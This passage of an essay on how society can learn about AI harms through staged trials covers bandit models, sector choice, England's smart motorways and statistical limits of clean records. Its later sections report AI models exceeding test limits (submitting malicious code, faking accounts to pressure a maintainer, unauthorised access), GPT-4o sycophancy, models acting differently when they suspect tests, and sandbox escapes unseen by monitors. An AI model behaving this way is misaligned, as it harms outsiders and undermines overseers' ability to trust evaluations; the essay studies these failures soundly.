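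He uses education as an example. Generative AI makes it harder to assess students and might demotivate them, but over a longer period it also gives them new and more personal ways to learn. A short study could find the first effect and miss the second, so a regulator might delay a harmless technology. A short study can also miss a harm. For example, a social media algorithm might look innocuous in a brief test but change behaviour more broadly once people use it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument for general readers, also lists misinformation and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

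That argument is convincing for harms that come from many people using AI at once. Employers can still learn something from covering letters if one applicant uses a chatbot to write one, but they may stop reading them if every applicant does. Researchers would not have discovered this by studying a single applicant.

Many other harms appear only with real users, but a small trial can reveal them. A trial with about 1,000 high-school students was enough to find that unrestricted access to GPT-4 during practice lowered exam scores. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study regulation when developers can reduce uncertainty by "beta testing" an algorithm before its public release. In their proposal, a regulator first decides whether to release the algorithm immediately or test it in a sandbox. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether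 to release or withdraw it. Gans's two categories barely cover such small trials, because his learning by doing requires a large share of the economy and his laboratory requires no users.

### How much use does it take?

Fisher and Hanemann raised the same difficulty about land. They argued that even where only development can provide the information, it matters how much development is needed. One of the economists they were answering had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. Gans assumes that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to adoption, so the last tenth of the economy to adopt adds as much to that chance as the first.

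The choice between these assumptions can reverse the conclusion. Return to the planner with a 30% prior who cannot reverse adoption and who, under Gans's assumption, should never adopt. Suppose instead that adoption in 10% of the economy would certainly expose any harm. The trial would bring an expected loss of 0.02 in the first period. In the second, the planner would expand if AI was safe and otherwise leave 10% of the economy stuck with it, which gives

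$$-0.02 + 0.9\,(0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 3) \approx 0.53.$$

That is better than the 0.43 from full adoption when adoption is reversible and learning is proportional.

For harms that strike one person at a time, learning is closer to this second assumption. If a clinical tool injured one patient in 10,000, a trial the size of Penda's would have an 87% chance of including at least one injury. Doubling the number of visits would raise that chance only to 98%, so we would learn far less from the second half of the visits than from the first. For harms that depend on everyone using AI, the pattern may be the opposite, with small trials revealing almost nothing. Some harms may need both wide use and time to appear, and Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this by combining the two kinds of learning.

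### Using and exploring

A two-period model cannot represent trying a technology for a while and deciding each year, from the record so far, whether to continue. Economists and statisticians study that problem with *bandit* models, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". In the simplest version, a gambler repeatedly chooses between a machine with known payouts and one with unknown payouts. The known machine gives a reliable return, but the gambler learns nothing by playing it. Because playing the unknown machine helps the gambler learn whether to play it in future, the gambler should sometimes choose it even when its expected return today is lower.

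In many bandit models the news is good, such as a research breakthrough. A researcher waiting for one becomes more pessimistic each day it fails to arrive, and eventually gives up. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies the opposite case, in which the news is bad. Users choose between a safe technology with a known cost and a risky one that is either good or bad. In the simpler version of the model, a good technology never breaks down, so one breakdown proves that the technology is bad. Each day without a breakdown makes users more confident. Anyone who was right to start should therefore continue until the first breakdown, and the only difficult decision is whether to start.

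Their solution gives the highest probability of the technology being bad at which it is still worth trying. With one user, it is

$$p^* = \frac{(r+\lambda_1)\,s}{(rh+s)\,\lambda_1},$$

where $s$ is the yearly cost of the safe technology, $\lambda_1$ is the number of breakdowns a bad technology has per year on average, $h$ is the cost of each breakdown, and $r$ is the discount rate. With $N$ users who follow a common plan and share what they learn, $N\lambda_1$ replaces $\lambda_1$ in the first bracket and $Ns$ replaces $s$ in the second.

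In this example, which uses numbers close to Gans's, the safe technology costs 1 a year, a bad one costs 4 a year on average, and the discount rate is 10%. A user who looked only at today's expected cost would always stop when the probability that the technology is bad reached 25%. The table varies only how the bad technology's cost is spread over time, keeping the average the same.

| A bad technology breaks down on average every | Cost of each breakdown | One user should try it up to | Ten users with a common plan should try it up to |
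|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 10 | 62.5% | 93% |
| 25 years | 100 | 32% | 62.5% |
| 250 years | 1,000 | 26% | 32% |

When breakdowns are frequent and minor, it is worth trying a technology even if it is more likely to be bad than good. If it is bad, the user loses 10 finding out and then returns to the safe technology, whereas a good technology saves 1 every year forever. When breakdowns are rare and ruinous, learning by doing hardly changes the decision, because the first breakdown, which reveals that the technology is bad, also does the damage.

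Learning by doing is therefore a much better argument for trying AI where it would make frequent, small and visible mistakes than where people fear a single catastrophe. The two cases look the same in Gans's model, because damage there is a steady amount per period. Users in Keller and Rady's model can also switch back without loss, so the table is too favourable to sectors where adoption is hard to reverse.

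A single mistake is rarely conclusive in practice. Doctors make errors without AI, and a clinical tool that made some errors could still be an improvement. In Keller and Rady's more general version, even a good technology breaks down occasionally. Users may reasonably keep using it after a breakdown if they were confident enough beforehand. The best plan still has a single cut-off, but there is no simple formula for it.

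### Waiting for others to try it

Keller and Rady give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which both wanted to replace nickel–cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350. Airbus learned from Boeing's planes without having fires on its own.

This gives everyone a reason to let somebody else go first. In the top row of the table, a common plan would have all ten users try the technology at any probability up to 93%. If they decide separately, Keller and Rady's equations imply that they all use it fully only up to about 27%. Between about 27% and 69%, each uses it for only part of the work and relies partly on the others' experience. Above that, nobody uses it. A single user with nobody to learn from would stop at 62.5%. The ten still experiment at higher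 probabilities than that because one user's clean record encourages the others to add to the evidence.

The problem also arises when adoption is irreversible. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey, explains that people who can postpone such a decision and watch others may wait too long, because those who act early provide free information. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, model irreversible adoption when feedback arrives slowly. In their model, adopting today speeds up learning for everyone, while waiting lets people decide later with more information. People who decide for themselves ignore the value of the information their adoption gives others.

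Firms that ignore the harm AI does to others adopt it too quickly, which is the usual concern, but ignoring what others could learn from their experience pushes them to adopt too little. Which effect is larger will differ between sectors. Gans points out that governments face the second problem too, because countries can learn from each other's AI policies, and he therefore expects too little of this learning to happen.

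## Which sectors should go first, and what can they teach the others?

A regulator choosing which sector goes first should consider what other sectors could learn from it, as well as that sector's own gains and losses. In a good first sector, failures would do little harm and come to light quickly, people could go back to the old way of working, and the findings would be relevant to the sectors still waiting.

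In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should adopt sooner if the potential damage is smaller or if it has a lower chance of being unable to stop using the technology. The model gives no reason to choose sectors for their feedback or relevance, because learning in it does not depend on which sectors adopt.

### What makes a good first sector

Judging whether a technology does *small harm* requires adding up the harm to everyone it affects. A homework tool that lowers each pupil's score by a few marks can add up to a large harm across a school system, even though it harms each pupil far less than a triage tool harms a patient with a heart attack by keeping them at home.

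How easily an organization can reverse its adoption of AI depends partly on its own choices. A school that drops a chatbot after a term still has its teachers and textbooks. A bank that dismissed its loan officers when it bought a lending model would have to hire and train new ones if it dropped the model.

Whether a sector gives *quick and visible feedback* depends on what people measure. The school trial with GPT-4 would have looked like a success if it hadn't included an exam. Applicants can't see bias in lending, so lending is a poor first sector unless somebody compares matched applications, which would make it a much better one.

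The *relevance* of a finding to other sectors depends on why the technology failed. A fault in the model itself may affect every sector that uses the model, but a problem caused by local routine, such as the late note-taking at Penda's clinics, is mostly specific to the place where it was found. It is harder to tell whether failures caused by people's reactions to AI will recur elsewhere. Loan officers might ignore correct warnings as the clinicians in Nairobi did, but their workloads and reasons to be careful are different.

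Sectors where failures do little harm often teach little about more dangerous ones, because the features that make a sector dangerous can also change how the technology fails there. Fraudsters have little reason to manipulate a homework tutor but a strong reason to manipulate a lending model, so a year of safe tutoring is almost no evidence that a lending model would resist fraud. Regulators can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing the first users instead of the first sector, for example by letting people who defend computer networks use a powerful model before potential attackers can.

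### A two-sector example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Sector A gains 1 if the technology works there and loses 2 if it has a hidden flaw, while sector B gains 4 or loses 20. Each has a 30% chance of a flaw. Without further information, the expected value of adoption is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.1$ in A and $0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 20 = -3.2$ in B, so a regulator would allow adoption in A but not in B.

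A trial in A reveals for certain whether the technology is flawed there. With probability $r$, B is in the same state as A. Otherwise A's result is irrelevant to B, which has its own independent 30% chance of a flaw. After a clean trial in A, B can be flawed only if A's result was irrelevant, so

$$P(\text{B flawed} \mid \text{A clean}) = 0.3(1-r).$$

A flaw turns B's gain of 4 into a loss of 20, a difference of 24. The expected gain from opening B is therefore

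$$4 - 24 \times 0.3(1-r) = 4 - 7.2(1-r),$$

which is positive only if $r$ is above about 0.44.

| Probability $r$ that B shares A's state | Chance that B is flawed after a clean trial in A | Expected gain from opening B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | −3.20 |
| 0.4 | 18% | −0.32 |
| 0.6 | 12% | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | 6% | 2.56 |
| 1 | 0% | 4.00 |

At $r = 0.4$, a clean trial in A lowers the risk in B considerably, but B stays closed, as it would have without the trial. At $r = 0.8$, a clean trial leads to B opening, with an expected gain of 2.56. The trial has a 70% chance of coming out clean, so the expected gain from B before the trial begins is 1.79, about 18 times A's own expected gain.

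The safest sector can therefore be the wrong place to start. Suppose that $r$ is only 0.4 for sector A, but that a third sector, C, resembles B more closely, with an $r$ of 0.8. C also has a 30% chance of a flaw, and it loses 6 if the flaw exists and gains 1 if not, so a trial there has an expected loss of 1.1. A regulator who judged each sector separately would open A and keep C closed. But when the value of possibly opening B is included, a trial in C is worth $-1.1 + 1.79 = 0.69$, compared with 0.1 for a trial in A. Acemoglu and Lensman's order of adoption begins with the mildest sector, so it would not put C first.

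The example also assumes that the trial never misses a flaw. If it missed half of them, A would still have about an 18% chance of being flawed after a clean trial. B breaks even at a 16.7% chance of being flawed, so it should stay closed even if the two sectors were certain to be in the same state. At $r = 0.8$, the trial would have to catch at least 64% of flaws before a clean result could justify opening B. A sector whose failures stay hidden is therefore a poor first choice, even if it is highly relevant to the others.

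### Nearby and distant uses

Economists have studied this problem with models in which similar choices have similar results. *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error* (Callander, 2011) represents the unknown link between choices and outcomes as a Brownian motion, the jagged path of a randomly drifting quantity. When someone tries one option, everyone learns a lot about similar options and less about more distant ones. *Learning in a Correlated World* (Bardhi and Callander, 2026) surveys the literature based on this idea, including its uses in studying innovation.

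*Social Experimentation with Interdependent and Expanding Technologies* (Garfagnini and Strulovici, 2016) studies firms that try new technologies one after another. One of its examples is Afinitor, a drug that Novartis developed for kidney cancer and, because it worked, then tested against breast cancer.

In their model, every technology has a position on a line. Beyond the furthest technology anyone has tried, uncertainty about the payoff, measured by its variance, grows in proportion to the distance. For a technology at $x$ that lies between two tried ones at $x_l$ and $x_r$, the variance is

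$$\frac{(x-x_l)(x_r-x)}{x_r-x_l}\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how quickly outcomes diverge along the line.

Suppose we arrange uses of AI on such a line, from mild to dangerous. A society has tried uses up to position 2 and wants to know about one at position 10, where the variance is $8\sigma^2$. A trial at position 6 would halve that variance. A trial at position 1 would not reduce it, because the society already has a closer result. If another country had tried a use at position 14, the variance at 10 would fall to about $2.7\sigma^2$. So after the first few mild sectors, further mild trials may add nothing to what people know about the dangerous ones.

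Garfagnini and Strulovici also find that people eventually stop, for good, trying to go beyond the furthest technology tested so far. After a bad enough result there, they expect everything beyond it to disappoint too, so nobody thinks it worth testing. If people reason this way about AI, a trial that fails for reasons specific to that trial could put them off neighbouring uses that would have worked, which is another reason to choose the first sector carefully.

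A single line is too simple for AI, because two uses can be close in subject but fail in very different ways. In the triage tests described earlier, models underrated far more emergencies when they replied in prose to a patient's ordinary language than when they answered exam questions about the same cases. Most people would have placed those two uses close together on the line. A regulator who guesses $r$ from the subject matter could easily guess too high.

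### England's smart motorways

English roads provide a long record of what can happen when a government expands a successful pilot. In September 2006, the authorities began to let drivers on a stretch of the M42 motorway use the hard shoulder, the emergency lane at the edge of the road. Edmund King, president of the AA, a motoring organisation, said in evidence to the House of Commons that drivers could use the lane only when the road was busy, that overhead gantries spanned the carriageway, and that there was a refuge for broken-down cars about every 500 metres.

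According to Highways Consultancy Group's *M42 MM Monitoring and Evaluation, Three Year Safety Review* (2011), accidents with injuries fell by 56%, from 183 in a three-year period before the scheme to 81 in its first three years. The number of people killed or seriously injured fell from 1.15 to 0.19 a month.

But the pilot had changed several things at once. For some months before the hard shoulder opened, the road had variable speed limits but still only three lanes. At the accident rate in that period, there would have been 114 accidents in three years. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came before anyone drove on the hard shoulder, although the review had only six months of data from that period. The pilot was better evidence for variable speed limits than for using the hard shoulder as a traffic lane.

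On the later "all lane running" motorways, which opened from 2014, the hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane. The Department for Transport's *Smart Motorway Safety Evidence Stocktake and Action Plan* (2020) gives the distance between places to stop on smart motorways as 0.3 to 1.6 miles. At 60 miles an hour, a driver passes a place to stop every 19 seconds with the pilot's spacing and every 96 seconds with the widest.

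Huw Merriman, who chaired the House of Commons Transport Committee, told MPs that the typical spacing on these roads was 2.5 km and that 40% of breakdowns there happened in a live lane. He also said that only 18% of all lane running motorways had technology to detect stopped vehicles by 2019, although his committee had been assured in 2016 that it would be fitted in future (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

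The pilot's success may have encouraged planners to space refuges farther apart, even though the closer spacing may have contributed to that success. Sarah Simpson told the House of Commons committee that a 2012 document on refuges treated the "very safe" record of smart motorways as an opportunity to save money with a less safe design.

The benefits carried over only in part. Highways England (now National Highways), the government-owned company that runs these roads, compared the first nine all lane running schemes with an estimate of what would have happened without them. The Department for Transport reported that the overall casualty rate was 18% lower than expected. The rate of deaths and serious injuries was 2% higher, which is within the margin of error, so the pilot's steep fall in the worst injuries did not reappear. We can't tell how much of the difference was due to the refuges,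 because the hard shoulder had also gone from part-time to permanent use, the roads were different, and most of the nine schemes had only one year of data. The M42 figures are also simple before-and-after comparisons, with small numbers of serious injuries.

The government has defended the safety data throughout. From 2015 to 2018, all lane running motorways had 0.11 deaths per hundred million vehicle miles, compared with 0.16 on conventional motorways. Serious injuries were slightly more frequent, at 1.3 compared with 1.1. The Department for Transport explained that moving vehicles were more likely to hit stopped ones on smart motorways without a permanent hard shoulder, but less likely to hit each other. It concluded that smart motorways were at least as safe as conventional ones "in most ways", but "not in every way".

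In its reply to MPs, published in the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Rollout and safety of smart motorways* (2022), the government denied that all lane running had been an unsafe change. It noted that the committee itself opposed bringing back the hard shoulder, because some drivers might divert to more dangerous local roads. National Highways' *Smart motorways evidence stocktake* reports that, in terms of deaths or serious injuries, all three types of smart motorway were safer overall than conventional motorways between 2018 and 2022.

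Critics have objected to both the design and the evidence. The AA, in *Smart motorway rollout paused* (2022), attributed the pilot's success to its closely spaced refuges. King says in GB News' *Tech failures on major motorways caused huge delays last year* that several stretches of the M1 now have a higher rate of deaths and serious injuries than before they lost the hard shoulder. The House of Commons Transport Committee's *The roll-out and safety of smart motorways* (2021) had called the data "limited and volatile". Only 29 of the 141 miles of all lane running motorway opened before 2020 had five years of safety data.

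The government had already moved back towards the pilot's design in 2020, when it set a new standard of a refuge every three-quarters of a mile where feasible. In 2022 it paused new schemes and promised £390 million for more than 150 extra refuges on existing roads. In April 2023 it cancelled new smart motorways. UK Parliament's *Roads Update* (2023) lists 11 paused schemes and three planned ones that the government dropped. The reasons it gives are lack of public confidence and cost pressures, and the government did not say that the roads were dangerous.

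The evidence is still incomplete. The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) confirms that National Highways has built 151 extra refuges, but says firm conclusions about the effect of the government's safety measures are not expected before 2028. Even though casualties on the network are counted carefully, that is 22 years after the pilot began.

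The M42 was a reasonable place to start because the pilot covered one stretch of road and operators could close the extra lane whenever they wanted. But its results were less relevant to later roads, which lacked some of its protections. A hospital trial of AI would have the same weakness if a doctor checked every recommendation and the health service then introduced the tool with one doctor for five wards. Even if the design stays the same, the results may not apply elsewhere when the pilot takes place only at unusually well-run sites.

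### When the model itself changes

General-purpose AI models change much faster than motorways, so a sceptic could argue that one sector's findings will describe an outdated product by the time they are ready. The school trial, for example, tested GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. A newer model might tutor better, or it might do more of the students' thinking for them, and we can't tell which from the trial's exam results.

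The two-sector example shows how quickly a finding might expire. Suppose each new version has an 80% chance of being in the same state as the one before it, and otherwise has an independent 30% chance of a flaw. If $r$ starts at 0.8, the chance that A's result still applies to B is $0.8 \times 0.8^2 = 0.51$ after two new versions and 0.41 after three. The break-even point is 0.44, so a clean trial in A would justify opening B after two new versions but not after three.

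The usual reply is that knowledge of procedures stays useful when the model is replaced. For example, Penda found that advice has to arrive before the patient leaves, and a better model would not affect when patients leave. If such a finding had a 95% chance of remaining true after each update, it would still justify opening sector B after 11 updates.

This reply is persuasive for procedures that depend mainly on people and workplaces, but weaker for those that depend on how often the model makes mistakes. A rule that a clinician must check every recommendation may work well while errors are common, then fail when errors become so rare that clinicians stop looking for them. A newer system might also act on its own where the old one only gave advice, which would remove the step at which people used to check.

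Which sector should go first also depends on whether findings about procedures last longer than findings about models. If they do, a regulator who wants to learn about AI in hospitals may learn more from a sector where professionals also review an AI's advice under time pressure than from one that uses the same model for something else.

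## How can early adoption raise risk or give false reassurance?

Even in a well-chosen sector, a trial can harm people who had no part in it or make the technology harder to give up. It can also reveal no problems even though the technology is dangerous, and so encourage a society to expand its use when it should have stopped.

### Harm beyond the trial

Restricting a trial to a few users does not limit how many people it can harm, especially if the AI system can act on the internet. In July 2026 a laboratory test far smaller than any pilot programme affected outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic builds into its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment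 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

The natural response is to limit what a system can access as well as how many people use it. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. But such limits make trials less informative. For example, people who try a medical chatbot that can't access patients' records will learn little about how it would behave if it could.

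*Dependence* builds up during a trial. Staff stop practising the old method and organisations fit their routines and software around the new one, so withdrawal becomes harder each month. A trial may therefore become irreversible before anyone finds a fault. In August 2025, OpenAI removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because users objected. Those users had a newer model to turn to, but a clinic whose staff had lost the habit of working without AI might have no fallback.

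Whole industries can become dependent too. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later reactors at the expense of safety and efficiency. He fears that by the time harms from today's AI designs emerge, it may be too late to switch to less harmful ones. He suggests public funding for designs that few developers are pursuing. Within a single trial, a comparison group like the one in Nairobi helps prevent dependence.

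Rivals may hurry to follow a trial because it shows them that a product works and that people want it. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in two months. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February, with an advertisement in which Bard made a factual error about a space telescope. We can't tell from this how much ChatGPT sped up Google's announcement. But a cap on one firm's trial doesn't slow its competitors, so a regulator who fears a rush has to cap the whole sector. Refusing every trial may not prevent a rush either, if firms can adopt the technology without permission. Society would then run the same risks without keeping records to learn from.

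Shared models can spread one fault to many sectors. Suppose ten sectors use AI, and each system has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten systems are faulty is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, and any fault would be in that model, the chance is one in ten. On average one sector is affected in both cases, but with a shared model there may be no unaffected sector to take over the work.

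In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made it sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default could not suit them all. The fault could therefore affect people who wanted help with homework as well as people who wanted health advice. OpenAI withdrew the update. Because one company controlled the model, it could remove the fault for everyone at once, whereas ten suppliers would each have had to find and fix their own. Sharing a model is therefore most dangerous when a fault does harm before anyone notices it.

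When sectors share a model, a trial in one is more informative about the others. But if the trial misses a fault in the model, every sector that adopts it because of the result will have the same fault.

### How much a clean record can rule out

Suppose a trial of $n$ uses ends without a serious harm. If every use has the same chance $f$ of causing one, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-f)^n$. To find the highest rate of harm still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

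$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After 10,000 uses without a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, another 100 million uses would result in 30,000 serious harms, though the real number might be zero.

For Penda's 20,589 visits, the limit is about 1.5 harms per 10,000, again assuming that staff notice every harm. If they noticed only one in five, the limit would be five times as high.

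*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no more deadly, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. By the time of the report, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers.

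The figure of 275 million miles was a minimum, because it assumed that nobody died. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Their calculation still holds, but fleets are much larger now, and Waymo has driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver.

People can learn faster by counting frequent events instead of rare ones. Human drivers are involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car does no worse. Counting frequent events helps only if they have the same causes as the rare ones. A car that avoids minor collisions in traffic might still fail to recognise a pedestrian at night.

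Waiting for proof also carries risks. At the 2013 rate, American road crashes would kill about 400,000 people during the 12.5 years that the test fleet would need. Nobody knew how many of those deaths self-driving cars would prevent, but a regulator who demanded proof before allowing any public use would have had to accept that delay. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars were safe, and recommended rules that could change as evidence arrived.

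### Whether the trial would have revealed the fault

The rule of three covers harms that people would recognise if they happened. For harms they might miss, we can use the earlier formula for a clean trial. Suppose the prior probability that a technology is harmful is 20%. A clean result lowers it to about 2% if the trial had a 90% chance of exposing a harmful technology, but only to about 17% if the trial had a 20% chance. The two trials could produce identical reports, so a regulator who mistakes the weaker trial for the stronger one will underestimate the probability of harm by a factor of about seven.

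More trials don't necessarily solve this. If each had an independent 20% chance of exposing the harm, ten clean trials would lower the probability to about 3%. But if all ten used the same method, and that method could not detect the harm, they would provide no more evidence than the first trial alone.

OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic update had this weakness. OpenAI reported that its offline evaluations before release generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. He thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule them on the basis of the automated evaluations and user trials.

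A measure that improves as the harm gets worse can make a good result into bad news. Suppose users would approve of a flattering model 90% of the time and a sound one 60% of the time. From a 20% prior that the model is a flatterer, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 27\%.$$

The users' approval should make the company more worried. Among other measures, OpenAI promised to let more people test models before release, but having more testers wouldn't help much if the company asked them only which answers they liked.

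The best way to detect faults is to search for them instead of waiting for complaints. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that found three incidents but missed a fourth. Anthropic had told its models that they were in simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed the three incidents in July 2026. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while collecting transcripts for outside reviewers, and it contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

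It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. The second clean result is much more reassuring than the first would have been, partly because the search could be checked against the known incidents. A pilot programme could test its monitoring by planting known faults in the records and counting how many the reviewers find.

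### Harms that take time or need many users

Even a careful search can't find a harm that has not happened yet. Doctors who are warned whenever they overlook something may gradually stop checking for themselves, and nobody will notice while the warnings keep coming. A test after one week showed which of Contractor and Reyes's students had kept their gains, but loss of skill among experienced professionals could take much longer to appear.

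Suppose a harmful tool takes three years on average to cause a visible loss of skill, and the loss has the same chance of appearing each month until it does. If we start with a 20% probability that a tool is harmful, the length of the trial makes a large difference to how much a lack of visible loss should reassure us.

| Length of trial | Chance of exposing a harmful tool | Probability of harm after a clean trial |
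|---|---|---|
| 11 weeks | 7% | 19% |
| 1 year | 28% | 15% |
| 3 years | 63% | 8% |
| 7 years | 90% | 2% |

Penda's study lasted about 11 weeks, which was long enough to find out whether clinicians responded to warnings but almost certainly too short to detect a loss of skill that developed over years. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

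Longer follow-up could remedy this, but the model would be long out of date by the end of a seven-year trial. A society can instead expand use after a shorter trial and keep following the first users, occasionally testing them without the tool. They would have used the tool for some years longer than everyone else, so a loss of skill would probably appear among them first. This works only if later users can still stop using the tool when that happens.

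Other harms appear only when many people use a technology. Gans points out that language models learn from people's writing while reducing the incentive to write. Later models would have noticeably less new text to learn from if most of the world's writers stopped writing, but not if only one town's residents did. If a harm begins only when 30% of an economy has adopted AI, a trial in 5% of the economy cannot reveal it. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance of such a harm should still see a 20% chance after any number of trials of that size that found no problems.

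A society can study some of these harms by concentrating the trial in one place. If every school in a town adopted a chatbot, researchers could see how teachers changed their homework and exams in response, even though the town was a tiny part of the country. Researchers can't observe worldwide effects, such as changes in the supply of new writing, without wide use, so each large expansion is a new experiment.

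Caps limit the damage from harms that nobody has found yet. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer who learns about a technology in private and a regulator who does not know what the developer might have learned. While no disaster happens, the developer may remain just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop. In the earlier example from Gans's model, society should stop if the probability of harm is above 25%, but a firm that bears only half the damage would continue up to 50%. If the firm's clean record had lowered the estimated probability from 45% to 35%, the firm would be more confident, but society would still be better off if it stopped.

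In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator gets the best worst-case result by leaving the developer free up to a fixed limit and then stopping it. The regulator can raise the limit later, but only if its own estimate of the danger changes. This protects the public from a developer's unjustified confidence, but it can also lead a regulator without expertise to hold back a safe technology for a long time.

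### Systems that suspect a test

A trial can also mislead if an AI system behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect tests.

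A model that suspects it is being tested may behave as it would anywhere else, or it may behave better, which can make a trial falsely reassuring. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take an illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. At Fable 5.2's rates, ten runs would have a 98% chance of revealing at least one shortcut without the statement, but only a 52% chance with it. peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on an artificial task.

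In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.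 A regulator who assumed that every model was hiding its worst behaviour could therefore reject a system that would have worked well in practice.

A pilot programme has an advantage over a test because its users bring real work. But a pilot in which a monitor checks every action may resemble a test, and OpenAI has found that AI agents write down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. OpenAI has begun to track directly how models' behaviour differs between tests and real use. A pilot could do the same by comparing the model's decisions in the trial with its decisions on similar cases in ordinary use, where the law and users' privacy allow.

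This comparison still relies on monitors that can recognise bad behaviour. AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

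Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the weakening has been faster than they expected. A pilot's chance of detecting harm can therefore fall when a supplier replaces the model, even if the monitoring stays the same. The pilot's staff would need to measure that chance again for each new model before treating another month without detected harm as reassuring.

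## How large should the first trial be, and which rules would bring it about?

A larger trial is more likely to expose a fault, but it also puts more people at risk. Guerreiro and colleagues work out the best size in a model with one AI system and $N$ people. During a trial period, $m$ people use the system. Afterwards, a planner releases it to everyone or withdraws it.

### Between no trial and full release

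The trial produces useful information about the system's harms with probability

$$\pi(m) = \left(\frac{m}{\kappa}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } m < \kappa,$$

and with certainty once $m$ reaches $\kappa$. The exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, so each extra user adds less to the chance of learning than the one before. With $\kappa = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a trial on 1,000 people has a 10% chance of producing information. Doubling that chance takes 4,000 people.

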